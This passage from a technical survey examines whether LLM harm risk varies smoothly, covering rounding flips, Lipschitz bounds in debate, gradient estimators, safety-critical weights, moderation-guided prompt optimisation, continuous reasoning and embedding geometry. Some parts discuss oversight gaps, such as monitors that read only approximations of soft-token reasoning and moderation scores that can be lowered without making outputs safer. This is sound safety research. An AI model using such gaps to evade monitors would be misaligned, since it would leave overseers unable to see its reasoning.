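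Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller. Over 32,640 steps on ordinary text, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips in bfloat16, 45 in the more precise 16-bit format float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic, which takes about twice the memory and computation. They also trained the model to keep its two leading logits further apart, which reduced the flips on the mathematics questions from 197 to 128 but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. The remaining flips still occurred at a typical gap of 0.125, because training does not change the rounding errors.

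Testing at only one sequence length can make a model look deterministic when it isn't. At a length of 512, the same researchers found no rounding differences at any batch size they tried, but at 384 rounding affected more than half of the steps in batches of 8 and 16. Fixing the shape of every calculation makes results repeatable. In Khan and R's experiment, it made generation with and without guessed tokens agree on all 100 prompts. But the risk still jumps where the logits cross, so a small change to the prompt or the weights can have the same effect that rounding had.

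Under sampling, the same rounding errors cause small changes in probability. In bfloat16, the typical error in the gap between the leading logits was 0.084. If "5" and "50" are exactly tied, an error of this size moves the probability of "50" by about 0.02 at $T = 1$ and by about 0.2 at $T = 0.1$. Under greedy decoding, it can change which dose the patient reads. The effect shrinks away from a tie because, for two tokens, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit gap is $p(1-p)/T$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in a token's probability depends on the probability itself, and attributes this to the flattening of the softmax. The pattern was the same across models and graphics processors. The paper also found more variation in larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had almost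 no effect on the logit gaps, so its effect may depend on the hardware and software.

Most flips do not affect safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* includes two greedy runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model on two collections of harmful requests. The two runs gave identical responses to 63% of the requests in the first collection and 55% in the second. The share of unsafe answers was 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other on the first collection, and 5.4% and 4.8% on the second. Averaging over hundreds of prompts hides most of the jumps, but each user gets one answer to one prompt. On the first collection, the gap between the two greedy runs' unsafe rates was as large as the gap between the highest and lowest rates in a series of runs at temperatures from 0 to 1. In that range, temperature made little measurable difference to the average risk, even though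 it determines whether the risk has a Lipschitz constant.

Raising the temperature to make expected risk smoother also makes it harder to predict whether a model will refuse a given request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful requests with different random seeds and measured how often a model switched between refusing and complying. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

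### A smoothness test that leaves out harm

*Entropy-informed Decoding* relies on a stronger assumption than the total variation bound. It assumes that the values of the best continuations of two candidate next tokens differ by at most a constant $\Lambda$ times the distance between the next-token distributions that follow those candidates. The paper's noise test used 100 prompts, 25 from each of four benchmarks. A line through the origin, fitted to the change in log-likelihood against the total variation shift, had a slope of 0.04, and the 95th percentile of the individual ratios of change to shift was 1.5.

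$\Lambda$ has to be at least as large as the largest ratio, so these figures do not estimate it. The ratio exceeded 1.5 for one disturbance in twenty, and we cannot tell from the percentile by how much. That 95th percentile is also nearly 40 times the fitted slope, so the typical case is a poor guide to the extreme ones. Random noise is unlikely to hit the worst direction, whereas an attacker would search for it. $\Lambda$ may also grow with length, since the paper allows it to be proportional to the number of remaining tokens.

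Log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of the model's own token probabilities, so noise that barely changes those probabilities usually barely changes the score. A harm score comes from a judge outside the model and has no such connection to the probabilities. After both "take 5" and "take 50", the next token is almost certainly "mg", so the two next-token distributions might be only 0.01 apart. If a judge scores the finished instructions 0 and 1, $\Lambda$ must be at least 100. This doesn't contradict the total variation bound, which compares distributions over whole texts, not just the next token. The paper warns that its assumption may fail for scores that change abruptly.

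### When a verdict rests on many human judgements

A similar condition appears in *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks too large for a person to check. Two models argue opposite sides, and a human judge examines only a small part of the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) model the task as a computation of $n$ steps, some of which put a yes-or-no question to a person. People are not perfectly consistent, so each question $z$ gets a "yes" with some probability $J(z)$. Let $V_J(x)$ be the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" on input $x$. It is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every other set of probabilities $J'$,

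$$|V_J(x) - V_{J'}(x)| \le K \cdot \max_z |J(z) - J'(z)| \quad \text{for all } x.$$

This limits how much the final verdict can depend on the judge's exact probabilities, but it doesn't require similar questions to get similar answers. If none of these probabilities changes by more than 0.01, the probability of the verdict changes by at most $0.01K$.

Every computation of $n$ steps meets the condition with $K$ of order $n$, because small differences add up over the steps as they do over a long text. If the probabilities differ by at most $\delta$, we can couple the two judges' answers so that they disagree at each step with probability at most $\delta$. The probability that they disagree at least once in $n$ steps is then at most $n\delta$, and if they never disagree, their verdicts are the same.

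The judge has to do much more work when $K$ is large. In the protocol, one model works through the computation and states a probability for each human judgement. The other model can stop the first at any step it disputes. The judge then answers the disputed question repeatedly to estimate the true probability. Errors of about $1/K$ at every step could add up to a different verdict, so the estimate must be more accurate than $1/K$. This takes a number of answers proportional to $K^2$. The published formula gives about 20 million answers even for $K = 1$, but the paper's computer-checked version uses different constants, so the growth rate matters more than this figure. Debate takes less work than checking all $n$ steps only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, and the general bound on $K$ is of order $n$, which is far larger.

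The size of $K$ depends on how the computation combines the answers. Suppose the verdict follows the majority of 1,000 independent answers, each "yes" with probability 0.9. Reversing it would take a shift of about 0.4 in the judge's probabilities, so $K$ is less than 2.5. Now suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, each of which passes with probability 0.9999, and is acceptable only if all of them pass. The probability of acceptance is 0.905. Lowering each clause's probability by 0.0001 reduces it to 0.819, so $K$ is more than 850. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use contracts to motivate their work, and mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If one bad comma can make a contract unacceptable, $K$ is likely to be large.

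Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, replace the two debaters with a single model but require a similar kind of stability, in which the verdict stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The judge can then check a random sample whose size is roughly 1 divided by that fraction. If the verdict depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made stable by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when individual people answer carelessly, but not with the contract. One bad clause accounts for a thousandth of the answers however many people read it, so the judge still needs on the order of 1,000 checks.

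## How are discrete outputs relaxed so that a risk score has a gradient?

Expected risk changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so it has a gradient. But the exact gradient is a sum over every possible text, which is too many to compute. Sampling one text and differentiating its score gives zero, because a tiny change in the logits almost never changes which text is sampled. One solution is to keep the sampled texts but weight their scores differently. Another is to give the judge a blend of tokens, which yields the gradient of a slightly different function.

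### Weighting the scores of real texts

Since $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, we can rewrite the gradient of the expected risk as

$$\nabla R = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla P(y) = \sum_y P(y)\; r(y)\,\nabla \log P(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from the model, so an analyst can estimate it by drawing some texts, multiplying each harm score by the gradient of that text's log-probability, and averaging the results. This is the *score-function estimator*, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. (Here "score" is the statistician's term for $\nabla \log P$, not the harm score.) The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true gradient. The judge doesn't need to be differentiable, so even a person could supply the harm scores.

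The drawback is high variance. In the dosage example, let $g$ be the logit of "50" minus the logit of "5", which is −3. At $T = 1$ the risk is $p = \sigma(g) = 0.047$, and its slope in $g$ is $p(1-p) = 0.045$. A draw of "50" contributes $1 - p = 0.953$ to the estimate of the slope, and a draw of "5", which occurs about 20 times in 21, contributes zero. The standard deviation of a single draw is 0.20, or 4.5 times the slope, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the slope takes about 2,000 draws. The ratio of standard deviation to slope is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so for an overdose that occurs once in a million answers, the same relative accuracy takes about 100 million draws.

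Subtracting a constant from every harm score doesn't change the average of the gradient estimates, because $\nabla \log P$ averages to zero, but it can reduce their variance. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. If the two doses were equally likely, subtracting the true average would eliminate the variance. At $p = 0.047$, it only reduces the standard deviation from 0.203 to 0.192.

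### Gumbel noise, a second temperature and the soft token

Gumbel-Softmax starts from another way of drawing a token. Give every token an alarm clock that rings after a random time, and let the clock of token $i$ ring at rate $p_i$. The rates add up to 1, so the probability that clock $i$ rings first is $p_i$. To simulate the race, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token. Then $-\log u_i$ is a random waiting time with mean 1, and dividing it by $p_i$ gives the clock the right rate. Taking minus the logarithm turns the shortest wait into the largest number:

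$$-\log\!\left(\frac{-\log u_i}{p_i}\right) = \log p_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = -\log(-\log u_i).$$

The term $\varepsilon_i$ is *Gumbel noise*, and picking the token with the largest $\log p_i + \varepsilon_i$ is an exact draw from the model. The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so we can hold it fixed while we differentiate. Only the choice of the largest number still has no useful slope. Gumbel-Softmax replaces this choice with a softmax:

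$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + \varepsilon_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + \varepsilon_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad s = \sum_i y_i\, e_i.$$

The vector $s$ is a *soft token*, an average of the token embeddings $e_i$ weighted by $y_i$. The temperature $\tau$, which is separate from the sampling temperature $T$, controls how close $s$ comes to a single token's embedding. Jang, Gu and Poole introduced the method in 2016, as did Maddison, Mnih and Teh, who called it the Concrete distribution.

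Suppose the random numbers in the dosage example are 0.4 for "5" and 0.9 for "50". The noisy values are then 0.04 and −0.80, so an ordinary draw would pick "5". The share of "50" in the soft token is 0.30 at $\tau = 1$, 0.16 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.0002 at $\tau = 0.1$.

If $y$ is the share of "50", its slope in the logit gap is $y(1-y)/\tau$. To compare the estimators, suppose the judge's score for a blend is simply its share of "50". The true slope is 0.045, and a single draw behaves as follows:

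| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| Score function, average risk subtracted | 0.045 | 0.19 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.072 | 0.07 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.046 | 0.27 |

At $\tau = 1$ the estimate varies little from draw to draw, but its average is 60% too high. The estimate is the slope of the relaxed score, and that score averages 0.113, while the risk is 0.047. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 removes nearly all of this bias but raises the standard deviation above that of the score-function estimator, because most draws then give a slope close to zero and the rare near-ties give slopes of up to 2.5.

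The *straight-through* estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013 for on–off units, avoids showing blends to the judge. In its Gumbel-Softmax version, the program passes the judge

$$\hat y = \text{onehot}(y) + y - [y],$$

where $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the weight on the largest entry and the brackets mark a copy that the program treats as constant when it differentiates. The last two terms cancel in value, so the judge scores a real token. In the backward pass only the middle term has a slope, so the program differentiates as if it had used the soft token. With the simple judge above, this gives the same slopes as ordinary Gumbel-Softmax. With any other judge, the result is in general neither the gradient of the risk nor the gradient of the relaxed score.

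### Why a low score for a blend bounds nothing

A real judge is a neural network, and its score for a blend of token embeddings need not equal the average of its scores for the individual tokens. Suppose the right dose is 5 mg, but a chatbot writes "1" half the time and "9" half the time, and the judge gives both a harm score of 1. If the embeddings of the digits are evenly spaced in order along a line, the average of the embeddings for "1" and "9" is the embedding for "5", which the judge scores 0. The relaxed risk is then 0, even though every patient gets a dangerous dose. If the judge's score rises steadily on either side of "5", training the chatbot to minimise the score of the averaged embedding would push it towards this even split.

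The error can also be large when one token has most of the probability. Suppose "5" is at 0, "50" is at 1, and the judge's score at a point $v$ between them is $\sigma(20(v - 0.5))$, which is nearly 0 at "5", rises steeply halfway, and is nearly 1 at "50". The average embedding is at 0.047, where the score is about 0.0001, but the average score over real texts is 0.047, or 400 times higher. Straight-through estimation also fails here because the judge's slope at both tokens is only 0.0009, which makes the estimated gradient at $\tau = 1$ nearly 700 times too small.

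A Lipschitz constant $L$ for the judge rules out a relaxed risk of zero only if it is less than 5% above its minimum. If the tokens are a distance $D$ apart, $L$ is at least $1/D$. The average embedding is $(1-p)D$ away from "50", so its score must be at least $1 - L(1-p)D$. This lower bound reaches zero when $L = 1.05/D$.

There is some evidence that language models ignore the smaller part of a blend. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, collected nearly a million reasoning steps in which the model QwQ-32B read soft tokens made from its own probabilities. They compared its next prediction with the predictions it made after reading only the most probable token or only the second most probable. The prediction after the soft token was nearly identical to the first of these and very different from the second. When they forced a 60–40 blend of two tokens with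 different meanings, both continuations were detectable in the early layers, but the one belonging to the second token faded in later layers. If a judge reads blends in this way, a soft token that is 95% "5" gets the score of "5". (Wu and colleagues tested reasoning models, not judges, and Marro and colleagues found points between tokens with distinct meanings of their own.)

Gumbel noise reduces the problem at low $\tau$, because most soft tokens then lie close to a real one. As $\tau$ falls to zero, the average relaxed score approaches the expected risk if the judge's score is continuous at the tokens. But at any fixed $\tau$, the gap between the two depends on the judge's scores between tokens. For example, if the harm score rises only very close to "50", the relaxed calculation would miss almost every overdose. Using a relaxed score to bound risk would require a separate bound on this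 gap.

### Using the gradient to find safety-critical weights

The relaxation can still be useful if it is only used to suggest candidates for further testing. Qi and colleagues use it to rank a model's weights by their effect on safety, then test the ranking on ordinary text. They give the model harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, relax its responses with Gumbel-Softmax, and pass the soft tokens to Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The probability that Llama Guard 3 assigns to "safe" is then differentiable with respect to the weights being ranked.

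The model and the judge may have different vocabularies, so a blend over one is meaningless to the other. Qi and colleagues connect them with a matrix $M$ that has a row for each of the judge's tokens and a column for each of the model's. An entry is 1 if the two tokens spell the same string and 0 otherwise. If $\tilde y$ is the relaxed response and $J$ the judge's probability of "safe", the chain rule gives

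$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial \tilde y}\cdot M \cdot \frac{\partial \tilde y}{\partial \theta}.$$

A token missing from the judge's vocabulary has a column of zeros, so it drops out of the calculation. This could matter for doses, because Llama 3 has a single token for "50" while Llama 2 splits it into digits. A judge with Llama 2's vocabulary would therefore receive no input for the overdose in a relaxed Llama 3 response.

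Finally, the researchers multiply each weight's gradient by a standard deviation computed from the model's weights, which estimates how far that weight is likely to move in training. Their ranking identified sensitive weights better than four existing methods did. In the noise test reported earlier, adding noise to the top 1% of weights under their ranking raised attack success on HarmBench to 59.1%, compared with at most 37.6% under the other rankings. The high-ranking weights were concentrated in the middle layers of ordinary models and mostly in the late layers of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

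Training only these weights on safe answers also worked well. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 100 training steps on the top 1% of weights cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, from 62.5% to 19.1%. The best competing method lowered it to 37.4%. On HarmBench the rate fell from 41.2% to either 5.2% or 9.1%; the paper gives both figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

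A third experiment did the opposite, training models on news, medicine or mathematics while changing only the lowest-ranked 10% of weights. Attack success rose by at most 2.0 percentage points (within 1%, according to the abstract), compared with 8.8 to 17.8 points when the researchers chose weights at random.

In all these tests, the models wrote ordinary text, which GPT-4o graded, and the prompts came from different collections than those used for the ranking. A poor relaxation could therefore have made the ranking inaccurate, but could not have made the measured attack rates look better than they were.

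### Estimating a gradient from a moderation score

If the judge is a commercial service, an analyst can't differentiate through it at all. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, use a *zeroth-order* method, which needs only the values of a function. They leave the response as ordinary text and change the embeddings of the prompt. Let $X$ be the list of these embeddings, and $\Phi(X)$ the score that OpenAI's moderation service gives to the response, taken as the highest of its scores for 13 kinds of harm. The method adds Gaussian noise $U_1, \dots, U_N$ to the embeddings, generates a response for each noisy prompt, and estimates the gradient as

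$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_k) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_k,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. Directions that raise the harm score get positive weight and those that lower it get negative weight. The program takes a step of fixed length against the estimated gradient, keeps the result close in direction to the original embeddings, and repeats until the score falls below 0.1, for at most ten rounds.

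The method estimates the gradient of a smoothed score, $\Phi_\mu(X)$, which is the average of $\Phi(X + \mu U)$ over the noise $U$. (Averaging over noise can also produce certificates, but this method doesn't produce them.) Saglam and Kalogerias assume that $\Phi$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so the smoothed score differs from the original by at most about $\mu L\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates in the prompt. To bound the error in the gradient, they also assume that the gradient of $\Phi$ is Lipschitz, and this bound grows as $n^{3/2}$. They note that queries alone can't verify either assumption, and that taking the highest of 13 scores can violate the assumption about the gradient.

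Even if the first condition holds, it guarantees little at this scale. A 20-token prompt with 1,152 coordinates per token, the smallest embedding size in their tests, has $n = 23{,}040$. With $\mu = 0.05$, one of the values they tried, the bound on the smoothing error is $7.6L$. Harm scores never differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if $L$ is below 0.13. They also sampled the responses at a temperature of 0.1, where small shifts in the logits have large effects.

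The table shows how many responses the moderation service flagged for 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 400 direct ones from HarmBench.

| Model | WildJailbreak, before | After | HarmBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

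On the first four models, the search took one or two steps on average. Three other defences left 85, 122 and 199 flagged responses when tested on Llama 3.1 with the WildJailbreak requests.

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the same service was used to guide the search and score the result. The program stops when the service's score is low, so the table mainly measures how often the search reached its target. The other defences had no access to that service. Scoring the responses with a different judge or human readers would show whether they had become safer or had only shifted to harms the service doesn't detect.

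It is also unclear how much the gradient helps lower the score. If the score is roughly linear over the range of the noise, the estimate from $N$ samples has a cosine of about $\sqrt{N/(N+n)}$ with the true gradient. Saglam and Kalogerias found eight samples sufficient. For the 20-token prompt, eight samples give a direction about 89 degrees from the true gradient, so almost all of each step is perpendicular to it. They suggest that prompts which trigger the search in Llama 3.1 tend to lie near a broad safe region, where a crude direction is enough. Drawing random noise until the moderation score drops would be a good comparison.

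In every case, the tokens nearest to the optimised embeddings were those of the original prompt. Converting these lower-risk embeddings back into text would recover the harmful request word for word, with its original risk. Risk can therefore vary greatly among vectors that decode to the same text, so a low score for one of them is no evidence about the risk of the text itself.

### Generators that put off the choice of a token

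Some models keep their output continuous during generation, so blends of tokens occur in normal operation as well as in the analysis. *Soft thinking* (Zhang et al., 2025) is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At each reasoning step, the model receives the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings instead of a sampled token. When the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the program switches to ordinary tokens for the answer. The user therefore reads ordinary text, which a judge can score as usual. But the reasoning is a series of vectors, and a monitor that reads only the top token at each step gets an approximation of it.

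Without noise, soft thinking behaves much like greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 72.1% accuracy across eight benchmarks with soft thinking, 71.6% with greedy decoding and 78.5% with ordinary sampling. Adding Gumbel noise to the blends improved the results.

Noise also makes it possible to train such models with the score-function estimator, which requires random choices. Butt and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each soft token, so the log-probability of the noisy vector $\tilde h$ is $-\lVert \tilde h - h \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the vector without noise and $\sigma$ is here the standard deviation of the noise. The reward comes from checking the final answer, so no judge has to score a blend. They got their best results by training with soft tokens and using ordinary tokens in deployment.

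*SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies Gumbel noise to the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.1$. Raising $\tau$ to 0.25 made training collapse. The paper attributes this to soft tokens falling outside the region covered by the model's original training, even though a weighted average always lies between real embeddings.

*Diffusion language models* offer another way to delay the choice. Most begin with a row of blank "mask" tokens and fill them in over many steps, several positions at a time. A position is usually final once filled. *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026) adds two earlier stages, in which a position holds first a blend of tokens and the mask, then a blend of tokens alone. When every position in a block reaches the second stage, the program converts the whole block to text, using the most probable token at each position. With one step per token, this raised average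 accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 22.0% to 39.5%, but with a quarter as many steps the gain was only 0.7 points.

Choosing the tokens at several positions independently can create a risk that none of the likely texts has. Suppose a model gives "500 mg" and "0.5 g" a probability of one half each, and both are correct. If the number and the unit are sampled independently, a quarter of the answers will be "500 g", a thousandfold overdose. A relaxed score has the same flaw if it blends each position separately, because the blend doesn't preserve which number belongs with which unit.

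Safety guidance can also act on the probabilities during these steps. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, build on a method called the Safety-Aware Denoiser, or SAD. (Steering a model's hidden states with barrier functions is a different technique.) At each step SAD compares the model's predicted token distribution $p$ with the distribution $q$ that a set of unsafe example texts would predict, and uses

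$$p + \beta\,(p - q)$$

in place of $p$. With the right $\beta$, which depends on how likely the current partial text is to come from unsafe data, this gives exactly the prediction for safe data. Calculating that $\beta$ would require a pass over most of the training data at every step, so SAD uses an estimate multiplied by a hand-tuned constant. Yusuf and colleagues state that the implementation therefore has no theoretical safety guarantee. If the model gives "50" a probability of 0.10 and the unsafe texts give it 0.90, then $\beta = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.02, but $\beta = 0.2$ would make it −0.06, which is not a probability.

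The study's own version, SADDER, applies the correction only at positions where the hidden state is closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones. With the model LLaDA and prompts likely to draw toxic continuations, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 38.6% to 32.4% with SAD and to 29.4% with SADDER. On a second set of prompts, SAD had the lower rate, at 27.1% against 29.9% for SADDER. Writing eight complete texts and keeping the one with the highest reward brought the rate below 20% on both sets, but took eight times the computation. That method has no relaxation gap because it scores only finished text. It did not help on one of the other models in the study.

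The program draws real tokens after each guided step, so the continuous phase is short. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (Sakurai, Pynadath and colleagues, 2026) keeps the continuous values and the tokens separate throughout. It attaches a vector of probabilities to each position to improve training and sampling. Averaging over these vectors exactly recovers the original random process for corrupting tokens, so the network still takes ordinary tokens as input rather than blends of them.

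Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, move furthest from predicting tokens. Their model, CALM, predicts one vector for every four tokens. A decoder then turns each vector into text by picking the highest-scoring token at each of the four positions. The decoder recovers over 99.9% of tokens. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.1% would still give a 1,000-token answer a 63% chance of at least one wrong token.

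Shao and colleagues' first version showed that distance between such vectors can be a poor guide to meaning. Trained only to reproduce its input, the system packed four tokens into 10 coordinates with the same accuracy, but a slightly changed vector could decode to completely unrelated text. They fixed this by using 128 coordinates and adding noise during training. The decoder now keeps its accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 per coordinate. This makes the decoded text stable against typical random errors, but it doesn't bound the effect of the worst error of the same size.

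CALM also has no softmax over its possible outputs, so nobody can compute the probability of a given text. The score-function estimator needs $\log P(y)$, so it can't be used in its usual form. A judge that scored the vectors directly would have a gradient, but its score could still differ from the risk of the text a patient reads, because the decoder chooses the tokens after the vectors are scored.

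## Do learned embeddings put texts of similar risk close together?

Any risk function on finitely many distinct points has some Lipschitz constant, so the practical question is whether a learned embedding makes that constant small. People use "smooth" for three different properties. A network is smooth if its output probabilities change slowly as its input vectors change. An embedding respects meaning if it places paraphrases close together and contradictions far apart. Risk is smooth in the embedding if nearby vectors have similar harm scores.

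A certificate about harm needs risk to vary smoothly across the embedding space. Neither a smooth network nor an embedding that groups texts by meaning guarantees this. A network that gives the same output for every input is perfectly smooth, but its output carries no information about meaning. An embedding that captures meaning could reasonably place "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" close together because both tell a patient how to take the same drug, even though only one is dangerous.

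### Stretching and blending tokens

The best evidence that language models treat text as continuous comes from Marro and colleagues, who gave six pretrained models inputs that no user could type. In one set of experiments they changed how long a token lasts. An attention layer, the part of the network that mixes information between tokens, computes a weighted average of one vector $v_k$ per token. The researchers multiplied each token's weight by a duration $t_k$:

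$$y = \frac{\sum_k t_k\, e^{s_k} v_k}{\sum_k t_k\, e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the network's own score for how relevant token $k$ is. With every duration set to 1, this is the ordinary calculation.

They then asked Llama 3 how many fruits appear in a sentence that repeats "apple" four times, while shortening those four tokens to as little as a tenth of their normal duration. The most probable answer moved from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1. Over 200 counting tasks of this kind, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would if duration made no difference. Shortening the steps in how-to guides and asking how many steps there were gave a ratio of 3.3. (The paper's headline figures of 190% and 205% more answers use different counting rules. Under the first rule, the second figure would be 228%.)

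The effect of shortening a number's duration depended on how the model splits numbers into tokens. When the researchers shortened the duration of one number in an addition problem, five of the models usually began to treat it as a single digit. In 92% to 100% of problems, answers that fitted a single digit became more probable than the correct answer at some duration. This happened in only 29% of problems in Llama 3, probably because it stores a two-digit number as one token, without a separate token for each digit. So a gradual path from "50" to "5" may exist in one model and not in another.

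Marro and colleagues also blended the embeddings of two tokens. As the blend moved from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3's answer to whether it was red changed gradually from yes to no, while Llama 3 called every blend a fruit. When asked for the most common colour, several models answered "green" for blends near the middle, where a simple mixture would have given red or yellow.

A network built from continuous functions has to produce continuous probabilities, so gradual change alone is weak evidence. The sensible answers in between are more surprising, but the most useful results for risk are the measurements of how fast the answers changed. The researchers took 50 pairs of objects, asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair, and moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. They then divided the steepest slope of the probability by its total range. A steady change along the whole path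 would give 1. The average was 6.2, as if the entire change happened steadily over about a sixth of the path.

In 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" also went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two endpoints. If harm scores behave the same way, points between two safe endpoints may be unsafe. But the experiment measured answers about fruit and animals, and nobody scored them for harm.

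### Do token embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

Blending produces points between tokens, but it doesn't show how the tokens themselves are arranged. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested that arrangement directly. A *manifold* is a space that looks flat, with a fixed number of dimensions, when you look closely enough. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold. Much work on neural networks assumes that data lie near a gently curved manifold.

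The test starts from one token and counts the tokens within a radius $r$ of it. If tokens are spread evenly over a manifold of dimension $d$, the count grows in proportion to $r^d$, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 4 on a surface and by 8 in a solid. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log(\text{count}) = d \log r + \text{constant},$$

which is a straight line with slope $d$. A bend in the line means that the dimension depends on how far from the token you look. The researchers reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes and the p-value is below 0.001. (The p-value is the probability of seeing so large a change if the hypothesis were true.)

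Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker hypothesis that allows some bends. On a long, narrow ribbon, the area within a small circle of radius $r$ grows as $r^2$, but once the circle is wider than the ribbon, the area grows only as $r$, so the slope of log area against log radius falls from 2 to 1. They prove that in a *fibre bundle*, which generalises the ribbon, the slope can fall as the radius grows but never rise. A significant rise therefore rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis as well. They looked for such a rise at a smaller and a larger radius around each token.

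| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle, smaller radius | Reject fibre bundle, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. That is close to the number expected by chance at a threshold of 0.001 without correcting for multiple testing, about 50 tokens in GPT2 and 32 in Llemma7B. The paper states that its p-values include this correction. Even if they didn't, multiplying the smallest p-value in each model by the number of tokens would give less than 0.01, so at least one rejection in each model is hard to explain by chance. The estimated dimensions also vary widely, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. At smaller radii in GPT2, a quarter of the tokens have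 an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more.

A bend counts as evidence only at radii below the manifold's *reach*, which is small when the manifold curves sharply. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If their estimate is too high, a sharply curved manifold could also explain the results.

Several of the irregular tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Pythia6.9B's list also includes the numbers "120" and "1990". The tokens "5" and "50" aren't on any of the lists, but they may still be irregular, because the test can reject regularity but can't confirm it.

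Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, and they leave the experiment to future work. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which irregularities in the token embeddings reach the output. Suppose a prompt has $w$ tokens, each with an embedding of $\ell$ coordinates that lies within a manifold of dimension $d$, and someone collects $m$ tokens of output. The theorem requires

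$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w.$$

The left-hand inequality is equivalent to $m\ell > 2wd$, which means the output has more than twice as many coordinates as the prompt space has dimensions. A typical network can then map the prompts without folding the space or mapping different prompts to the same output, so any irregularities in the prompt space remain in the output.

For Mistral7B, $w$ and $\ell$ are both 4,096 and the median estimate of $d$ at smaller radii is 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. Pythia6.9B needs 217. GPT2 needs 1,038, just over its limit of 1,024, and Llemma7B needs 8,193, about twice its limit of 4,096. With the lower dimensions estimated at larger radii, all four models meet the conditions.

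The theorem covers *generic* transformers, meaning nearly all of them in a mathematical sense, so a particular trained model could be an exception. It also guarantees only that an irregularity keeps its shape, not its size, so one that reaches the output may change the probabilities, and therefore the risk, very little.

### Does "not" move a sentence further than "the"?

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, test whether distance between sentence embeddings matches meaning, which regular spacing between tokens would not show. In their simple method, Concept Separation Curves, they make up to three versions of each sentence by inserting "not" before a randomly chosen word, and up to three more by inserting an article such as "the" instead. For Dutch, they use "niet", "de" and "het". They then compute the cosine similarity between each altered sentence and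 its original, which can fall as low as −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

If an embedding captures meaning, inserting "not" into a text should lower its similarity to the original much more than inserting "the" does. The researchers plot one curve for the similarities after inserting "not" and another for those after inserting an article, then measure the area the curves share. An overlap of 0 means the two distributions are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical.

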